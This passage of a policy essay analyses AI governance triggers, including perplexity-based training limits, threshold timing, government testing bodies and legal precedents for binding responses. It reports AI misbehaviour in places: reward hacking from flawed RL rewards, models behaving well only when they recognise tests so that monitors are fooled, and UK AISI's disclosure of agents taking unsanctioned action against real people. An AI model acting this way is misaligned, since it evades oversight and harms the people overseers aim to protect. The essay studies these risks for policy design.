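The trial also took eight months from its first sessions to publication, and models improved in that time. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models when the trial began, scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, about 30 points below the best Claude model on sale by late 2026. Anthropic says laboratory studies in general take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A trigger that depends on a full trial will therefore always be based on results from old models.

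Officials could reduce this problem by running the quick tests on the same models that the trial uses. They would then know roughly what laboratory success rate corresponds to each quick-test score, and could use that to interpret the scores of newer models. The comparison becomes less reliable as models move beyond the range of the trial, and it stops being useful once they answer nearly every quick-test question correctly. It would still be a better basis for a decision than quick tests alone.

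### OpenAI's perplexity limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which developers can measure before a model is finished. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers from the start.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a small chunk of text) that might come next. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the tokens that actually came next in a short passage. The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these, or about 2.8. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which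 here is about 1.04.

OpenAI tests its models on internal source code absent from their training data, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Log-perplexity on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Reaching 0.70 from the unreleased model would take about the same drop as the one from GPT-6.2 Astra to that model.

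Under the scheme, developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to train past it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers meet the milestone, they could continue to the next limit, which has its own milestone. Stopping is the default, so developers would stay at the limit if they were unsure whether they had met the milestone. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

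Perplexity has advantages as an indicator. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as soon as most tests do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Measuring it this early gives them more time to act, which matters when a response takes months.

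But the proposal is far from a complete trigger. Pachocki doesn't give a level or a starting date for the first limit, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and added that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they didn't say what the threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

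Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token will be 1.00 and 0.80. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word, would look closer to any fixed limit than they should. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, which seems right, since loss could be measured in a common unit such as the character. The bigger problem for an outside monitor is that OpenAI's test text is private.

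Kaplan answered Pachocki in December 2026. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. His first is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
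|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 on the same index, though all had a loss of 0.279. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over much of that period, progress came from adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing models, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss was falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster than before, with no comparable acceleration in capability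 scores. So a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

Ivanov has tried to measure how quickly a perplexity limit would become outdated. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning-model era, so the limit would have left about 52 percent of that progress unaffected (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to closed models, or to a world in which developers can't improve pretraining and put all their effort into other methods, where the share would presumably be higher.

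Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game a limit based on loss. A developer could make its loss look worse, and so stay on the permitted side of the limit, without much harm to the finished product. It could change how training winds down or add a second training objective. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but might otherwise be brilliant. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by distorting it. To look weak on a broad capability index, by contrast, it would have to make its product worse or deceive its auditors. I think distorting loss would be too tempting for any company that is close to a limit and behind a rival.

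The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's audit of four Claude models that had gone through the later training stages together, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was in a test. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitors to improve as well.

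Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention paid to AI's share of development work. A combination is harder to game than loss alone, but it needs a rule for cases where the indicators disagree, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3. Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure is adopted. Still, the figures in the table are hard to dispute, and they make perplexity a poor sole trigger for a restriction. It is a better trigger for starting an evaluation, where a mistake does little harm.

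### How early the trigger must fire

Suppose that once a trigger fires, officials need 2 months to evaluate the evidence, 3 to decide and 12 to make a rule, or 17 months in all. Suppose also that the runway, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, is 6 months. If the trigger fires only when a closed model becomes dangerous, the rule will arrive 11 months after an open-weight model matches it, when nobody can recall the weights. To be in time, the trigger must fire at least 11 months before any closed model reaches the danger level.

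If the indicator doubles every 4 months, 11 months is 2.75 doublings, and the threshold belongs at 2<sup>−2.75</sup>, or about 15 percent, of the danger level. In general, with a response time of T, a runway of R and a doubling time of D, the threshold as a share of the danger level is

2<sup>−(T − R)/D</sup>.

With T at 17 months, the answer changes a great deal with the other two numbers:

| Runway | Lead needed | Threshold if the indicator doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 8 months |
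|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 months | 9% | 30% |
| 6 months | 11 months | 15% | 39% |
| 12 months | 5 months | 42% | 65% |

Earlier access to models lets officials set a higher threshold. If the 6 months run from a closed model's public release, and officials can see models two to five months before that, the lead they need shrinks to between 6 and 9 months. With a doubling time of 4 months, the threshold can then rise to between 21 and 35 percent. But if officials insisted on an 8-month laboratory trial, like the one with the novices, the lead would grow to 17 months and the threshold would have to fall to about 5 percent.

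Officials also have to estimate the pace of progress, and recent figures show how far off that estimate can be. The ECI rises by points instead of doubling, so the lead is a number of points. At 16.6 points a year, an 11-month lead is about 15 points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger level had been 186.3, the score of Anthropic's unreleased November model. The threshold would have been about 171, which Claude Fable 5.1 crossed in August 2026, only three months before the danger level was reached and so eight months too late. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster between August and November, at about 42 points a year. At that pace, the lead would be 38.5 points and the threshold about 148, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025, some 19 months before the danger level and so eight months too early. The faster pace rests on three models from one company, and Anthropic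 tested its own models in more favourable settings than OpenAI's, but a government writing a trigger would hardly have had better data.

An early threshold causes false alarms, because an indicator at 15 percent of the danger level may never reach 100 percent. If each further doubling had an 80 percent chance, the indicator would reach the danger level in only about 54 percent of cases. A trigger that led straight to a restriction would then be wrong almost half the time, and after one or two such mistakes legislators would probably repeal the trigger.

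Splitting the trigger into two thresholds reduces this problem. The first only starts the drafting of the rule. The second, set at the danger level, starts the evaluation and decision that bring the rule into force. These two steps take 5 months, which fits inside a 6-month runway. Drafting takes 12 months and must be finished by the time of the decision, so it has to begin 7 months before the danger level is reached, at about 30 percent of that level. With the same odds for each doubling, about a third of first alarms would still be false, but each false alarm would waste only some officials' time.

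The burden of proof can also differ between the two stages. Failure to rule out danger is enough reason to draft a rule that may never apply. A government might want positive proof of danger before imposing the restriction itself, but it can require that only if evaluators can produce the proof within the 2 months set aside for evaluation. An 8-month laboratory trial would use up all the lead time before anyone had made a decision.

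## Building the capacity to monitor

A threshold at 15 or 30 percent of the danger level is useful only if someone competent measures the indicator on time. That work usually falls to a small office inside a larger ministry. Whether the office can do it depends partly on who controls its budget and who can stop its reports.

### What a monitor needs

An outsider can check for each of the things that a monitor needs:

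| Requirement | Evidence that it exists |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A statute that names the body, lists its tasks and obliges somebody to answer its findings |
| Staff | Filled posts, including specialists in biology and hacking, and a permanent head |
| Money | A budget line of its own that lasts several years and covers computing costs |
| Access before release | A legal power or signed agreements, and test dates earlier than release dates |
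| Secure facilities | Staff with security clearances, and sealed test networks that experts have tried to break out of |
| Duty to publish | A rule on what must appear and when, and some reports that embarrassed somebody |
| Survival through a change of government | The same tests before and after an election, with comparable scores |

A launch announcement doesn't show that a body meets any of these requirements. The best evidence is probably a dated list of every evaluation it has finished, because a body can't complete many without staff, money and access. Some requirements can partly replace others. For example, a body with a legal right to test a model doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. But without that right or an agreement with the developer, even a well-funded body can only test models that are already on sale.

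Continuity in monitoring matters because a deferral can easily outlast the government that made it. If a new administration changes the tests, its officials can't compare the new scores with the old ones to tell how fast the indicator is rising.

### The US testing centre

The US monitor began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office but kept the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center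 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre continued testing models. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements. But the agreements are voluntary, and no statute sets out the centre's tasks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

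The centre also has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so a third of that year's money is temporary. The staff is small but well regarded, and includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

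The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

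Supporters of this arrangement hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Either could happen, but the arrangement does weaken the separation between the people who measure the danger and the people who would have to act on it.

Test development is also slow. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, about 20 months after the partnership began. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Writing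 the questions presumably took only part of the 20 months, but the full period was longer than the entire 17-month response in the earlier example.

### The stop on publication

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's account of the story names Cairncross as one of them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, responded to the reports in a letter that month and pressed for publication to resume. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which supports the *Journal*'s account but does not establish who gave the instruction.

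The Associated Press's wording is too broad, though. NIST's list of the centre's output includes several items from after June, such as draft guidance on measuring uplift and assessments of Chinese models, but no new assessment of a US model.

The reports on Chinese models are quick and fairly useful. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June, and the centre finished testing it 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These findings amount to a government estimate of the policymaking runway of about six months for general ability and four for hacking. But the leading closed models are American, so a public monitor that reports only on Chinese models catching up will warn policymakers when the runway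 has already run out.

Even these reports may have become narrower. In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about the centre reportedly dropping content manipulation from its published evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

The centre's findings also seem to have had little effect inside the government. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The UK's institute was more visible in the companies' documents. Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre.

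Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at that stage, while a broader draft would have authorised $100 million. The smaller bill would protect the centre's existence more than it would expand its capacity. A later administration could not abolish the centre without Congress, but it could still ignore the centre's findings.

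### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gives the main role in cyber testing to agencies other than NIST. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. NIST has only a consulting role. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order was giving the centre's existing work to a new group.

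The order also asked for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners, and the public release may come later.

Thirty days is useful but short. In the earlier example, with a 17-month response, a 6-month runway and an indicator that doubles every 4 months, one extra month raises the right threshold from 15 to about 18 percent of the danger level. Gizmodo mentions an earlier draft with a 90-day window, which would have raised the threshold to 25 percent. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company that offers only a week is still within the framework.

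The threshold for a covered model, too, only determines which models this section of the order applies to, and crossing it doesn't trigger a restriction. The government can ask for access to a model above the threshold, but the developer can refuse. The order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. That disclaimer applies only to the section itself and doesn't limit other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. The government can therefore block some releases, but the order doesn't tie that power to any test result.

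The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing funds. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, is poorly placed to take on new work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and proposes to cut another $700 million from its budget.

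### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. By mid-October the government still hadn't released it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

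The order offers two reasons for secrecy. It presents advanced AI as a national security matter, and it promises companies confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. There is also a good technical reason to hide test questions. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use. But none of these reasons explains why the public can't read the rules for who submits a model, to whom, and when.

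The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An outside assessment would be difficult to fit into a 30-day window, but the assessor could check the tests and the threshold before a model arrives.

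### Whether a secret threshold can bind anyone

A secret threshold can bind a company that has seen it and agreed to it, as a confidential contract would. It can also bind officials if somebody with clearance, such as a congressional intelligence committee, checks what they do. But it can't bind the government towards the public, who get no more assurance from it than from a minister's promise to keep the matter under review. If a model scored 62 against a secret threshold of 60, and the director then decided that 65 would have been more sensible, nobody outside would learn that the model had crossed the threshold or that the threshold had moved.

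Secrecy also removes one of the main benefits of a conditional commitment, which is that developers can prepare safeguards before they reach the threshold. The three companies that reviewed the draft may know roughly what to expect. A smaller developer may not find out that its model is covered until it asks.

The government could fix much of this without revealing any test questions. It could publish the procedure, the date of each decision, and whether the model qualified. It could also commit to the secret threshold in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document that contains it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the string. If the document included some random text, outsiders couldn't work out the threshold by hashing their guesses. Once the government declassified the document, anyone could check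 that it was the original. Officials could still raise the threshold, but they couldn't hide the change permanently.

### The British and European monitors

The UK AI Security Institute has a more impressive testing record than the European Commission's AI Office, but the AI Office has far stronger legal powers.

| Requirement | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
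| Legal mandate | No statute | No regulatory powers | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK figure | More than three times the US figure | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Commission funds, including a €9 million tender for outside help on AI safety |
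| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Power to evaluate, mainly for models on the market |
| Secure facilities | Leads unclassified tests and works with defence and intelligence agencies | Works with cyber and defence agencies | Can appoint outside experts |
| Duty to publish | None | None, but it publishes regularly | Must list models with systemic risk |
| Survival | Kept its testing in 2025, but not its name or its leaders | Survived the 2024 change of government | Only new EU legislation can remove its powers |

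The figure for the UK budget is an estimate from two ratios. The Associated Press says the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's $15 million, which implies just under $90 million.

The UK institute lacks legal power, but its connections partly make up for this. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. In a factsheet, the UK government says that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the institute. However, the next prime minister could choose another adviser and ignore the institute's findings.

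UK AISI also publishes information that it might have preferred to hide. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The incident exposed a serious weakness in the institute's test environment. The disclosure is better evidence of independence than favourable reports would be, and it gives other monitors a reason to check their own networks.

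The main change in Brussels came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

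These powers make it much harder for a developer to refuse a test, but the office still needs people who can run one. Its roughly 125 staff also work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, and only one of its units specialises in AI safety. A dated list of completed evaluations, like the US centre's count of more than 40, would be the best evidence that the office can use its powers.

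### What a working monitor can still miss

Models that companies use only internally are the most obvious gap. The US order's 30-day window comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it never applies to a model that the developer keeps to itself. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet an internal model can already be writing code with access to company systems, and thieves could steal its weights. The US centre has tested some unreleased models, but only with the developers' agreement. To close this gap, a law would have to require access when a model finishes training or starts doing substantial work inside the company.

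A model that recognises tests can also mislead a monitor that has full access. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. The monitor will see misbehaviour in 1 percent of test runs. If the developer's next model misbehaves in 0.5 percent of test runs, its behaviour may have improved, or it may recognise 90 percent of tests instead of 80. The monitor can't tell which from the score alone. It can learn more by comparing test results with records of real use, but it needs the developer's permission or a legal right to see the records.

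Other harms appear only after release, when users give a model new tools, retrain it or find a way around its safeguards. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a good safeguard score on release day is weak evidence about the copies in use a month later. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The US order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but a flaw that a criminal found with an AI model looks much like any other. Unless investigators recover the attacker's prompts or the developer searches its own logs, the monitor may never learn that a model was involved.

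## Making the response follow from the trigger

A monitor's report can arrive on time and still change nothing if nobody acts on it. By then, the people who made the commitment may have left office or come to regret it, so it matters a great deal what happens if nobody acts.

### Four degrees of commitment

In the earlier hypothetical, a country must start checking the identities of a model's customers once the model breaches 50 of 100 test networks. The government could bind itself to that response in four ways, from loosest to tightest.

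| Form of response | Example | What follows if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to consider action | The minister will "look again" at identity checks | Nothing |
| Duty to decide and give reasons by a date | The minister must publish a decision within 60 days | The minister breaks the law, but no checks begin |
| Restriction that takes effect unless someone stops it | Checks begin on day 90 unless the minister cancels them | Checks begin |
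| Fully automatic rule | Checks begin on day 90, and nobody has the power to cancel them | Checks begin, and only a new law can end them |

A promise to consider action is easy to agree on, and it suits a danger that nobody can measure well yet. If the only available test is crude, officials should be free to conclude that a high score means little. But such a promise also lets them deliberate for years without deciding.

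A duty to decide makes one named person answer yes or no in public, with reasons that critics can check. American courts can order an agency to make a legally required decision, though they usually can't tell it what to decide. An official who dislikes the response can still refuse or delay the finding that triggers it. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires limits on vehicle emissions once the Environmental Protection Agency judges that a pollutant endangers the public. In April 2007 the Supreme Court told the agency that it couldn't avoid the question for greenhouse gases on policy grounds. The agency made the finding in December 2009, under a new president.

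If a restriction takes effect unless someone stops it, its opponents must persuade a minister or a majority of legislators to cancel it. Officials also have to draft the restriction in advance, which removes the longest step from the response. But if a single minister can cancel the restriction, one who is friendly to its opponents may be willing to do so.

A fully automatic rule leaves nobody to lobby when the trigger fires, and developers can plan for it. But it works badly if its indicator is a poor measure of the risk. An automatic perplexity limit, for example, could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

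Whether to include a power to cancel therefore depends mainly on the quality of the trigger. Suppose, as before, that the harm causes a loss of 100 units, that a restriction fully prevents it but causes a loss of 12, and that two-thirds of alarms are real. Let x be the chance that officials cancel the restriction after a real alarm, and y the chance that they cancel it after a false one. On average, the power to cancel avoids a loss of (1/3) × 12y = 4y and adds a loss of (2/3) × 88x, or about 59x. It is worth having only if officials are at least about 15 times as likely to cancel after a false alarm as after a real one. If they cancel after 60 percent of false alarms, they must cancel after no more than about 4 percent of real ones. With a worse trigger, for which only three in ten alarms are real, they need to be only about 3 times as likely to cancel after a false alarm.

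### Why promisers change their minds

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government can have good reasons to break its promises. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up with houses and dams it didn't want. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

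The same thing can happen with an AI model. When a government promises a restriction, the product it would restrict doesn't exist yet. By the time the trigger fires, the product may have millions of users, including government departments. Suppose the restriction would prevent 20 units of expected harm, but would itself cause 12 units of harm if imposed before businesses rely on the model and 25 if imposed afterwards. The government is right to make the promise, but once businesses rely on the model, breaking it would do less harm by the government's own estimates. A developer that expects this has a reason to sign up customers quickly and little reason to prepare safeguards.

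Lobbying and elections make the problem worse, but in the example it arises without either. The remedy is to respond before anyone depends on the product, or to give the decision to someone whose interests change less. Many countries did the latter with interest rates when they made their central banks independent.

A good commitment should let officials change their planned response if they learn that a test was faulty or that the danger is smaller than they feared, but not merely because the product has become popular.

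### When an escape clause is justified

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that lets a strict central banker set interest rates but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. This works better than having a banker whom nobody can overrule or one whom the government can overrule without penalty. The penalty deters the government from interfering over ordinary disturbances, but the government will still step in when an extreme one makes the banker's policy very damaging. Using an escape clause in an AI commitment should likewise be possible but carry a penalty.

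Many clauses in company policies concern competitors. Anthropic's policy has had an escape clause of this kind, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

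The argument for such clauses is reasonable for a single company but dangerous if every company acts on it. Suppose any of five developers could release a model that does 30 units of harm, and further releases would add no more. Each developer loses 4 units by holding back, so if all five hold back, they lose 20 units to prevent 30. But a developer that expects even one rival to go ahead will see that holding back would lose it 4 units and prevent nothing. If all five expect this, they can all invoke the clause honestly, and the harm happens.

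A government has a weaker excuse, because it can restrict all five developers at once. Only foreign models can defeat its rule, and only if people in the country can get them. A competitor clause is easiest to justify when

- the rival's model is already available and scores about as high on the test used for the trigger;
- somebody other than the promiser confirms the score;
- the promiser announces that it is using the clause;
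- the clause lifts only the safeguards that have become pointless, and for a fixed period such as 90 days.

A prediction that a rival will soon catch up should not be enough. The US testing centre put one Chinese open-weight model four to six months behind the leading American models, so an American developer could almost always make such a prediction.

### What American law allows

Congress can pass a restriction now that takes effect only when an official finds that a particular condition has been met. Lawyers call this contingent legislation, and the Supreme Court approved it in Field v. Clark (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose own duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. Importers objected that Congress had given away its power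 to make laws. The Court answered that Congress had already set the duties that would apply, and that the president was "the mere agent of the law-making department" who determined whether the condition had been met.

J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928) extended this to responses that vary in size. Under a 1922 law, the president could raise or lower a duty by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. Calvin Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court applied the same test in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) when it upheld a fund for telephone and internet access.

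A law that imposed identity checks once the Commerce Secretary certified a score of 50 would be close to the one in Field. Other cases limit what Congress can do:

- The law must contain a standard. In Panama Refining v. Ryan (1935), the Court struck down a power to ban interstate shipments of oil produced in breach of state limits, because Congress hadn't told the president when to use it.
- Congress can't keep a right to cancel the restriction by a vote of one chamber. Since INS v. Chadha (1983), it has to pass a new law, which the president can veto.
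- The official who sets off the restriction can't be one whom Congress controls. Bowsher v. Synar (1986) struck down the automatic part of a deficit law because it gave the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove, the final say over the size of spending cuts.
- A president can't have a free hand to cancel parts of a law. The Court struck down the line-item veto in Clinton v. City of New York (1998), and contrasted it with the tariff law in Field, under which the president had to act once he found that a condition had arisen. An escape clause is therefore safer if it also depends on a finding.

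None of this stops a later Congress from repealing the law.

### Three triggers in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has had triggers of three strengths. The weakest is the Medicare funding warning, which Congress created in 2003. Each year the programme's trustees project its finances over seven fiscal years. They must report if they expect general revenue, mostly income taxes, to pay for more than 45 percent of spending in any of those years. Two such reports in a row produce a warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of sending Congress the next budget, and Congress must consider it under a fast-track procedure.

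The trustees issued a warning every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to at least 2024. George W. Bush answered the first in February 2008 with a bill that would have limited malpractice suits and charged wealthier people more for drug cover. The House switched off the fast-track procedure that July, and the bill died without a vote in either chamber. Later presidents sent no bill in response. The executive branch treats the duty to send one as advisory, because the Constitution leaves presidents to judge what to recommend to Congress. The threshold was also poorly chosen, because general revenue pays for about three-quarters of the parts of Medicare that cover doctors and drugs, so its share rises as those parts grow, whether or not the programme is in trouble.

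The Independent Payment Advisory Board was much stronger. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Medicare's chief actuary compared projected growth in spending per person with a target, every year from 2013. If projected growth exceeded the target, the board of 15 experts had to propose cuts, and the health secretary had to write them if the board didn't. The cuts would take effect unless Congress replaced them with others that saved as much, or the Senate waived that requirement by a three-fifths majority.

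This trigger never fired. In 2013 the actuary projected growth of 1.15 percent a year against a target of 3.03 percent, and growth stayed below the target in all four later rounds. Nobody ever joined the board. Doctors' groups and drug companies campaigned against it, and many members of Congress disliked the idea of unelected experts cutting payments. In 2017 the trustees predicted that the trigger would first fire in 2021, but the House voted 307 to 111 for repeal that November, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

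An older, fully automatic formula, in force from 1998, cut doctors' fees whenever spending on doctors outgrew a target. It cut fees by 4.8 percent in 2002. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to stop further cuts, but the shortfall accumulated, and the cut due in 2015 had reached about 21 percent. Congress then repealed the formula.

Presidents ignored the weak trigger, and Congress repealed the strong one before it fired and overrode the automatic one almost every time. In each case the response would have hurt well-organised groups, while the benefits would have been spread thinly over taxpayers. A restriction on a popular AI model would have the same problem. The threat of a cut under the fee formula still had some influence even when the cut didn't happen, since Congress usually paid for the reprieves with savings elsewhere in the health budget.

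### Cod quotas in the Barents Sea

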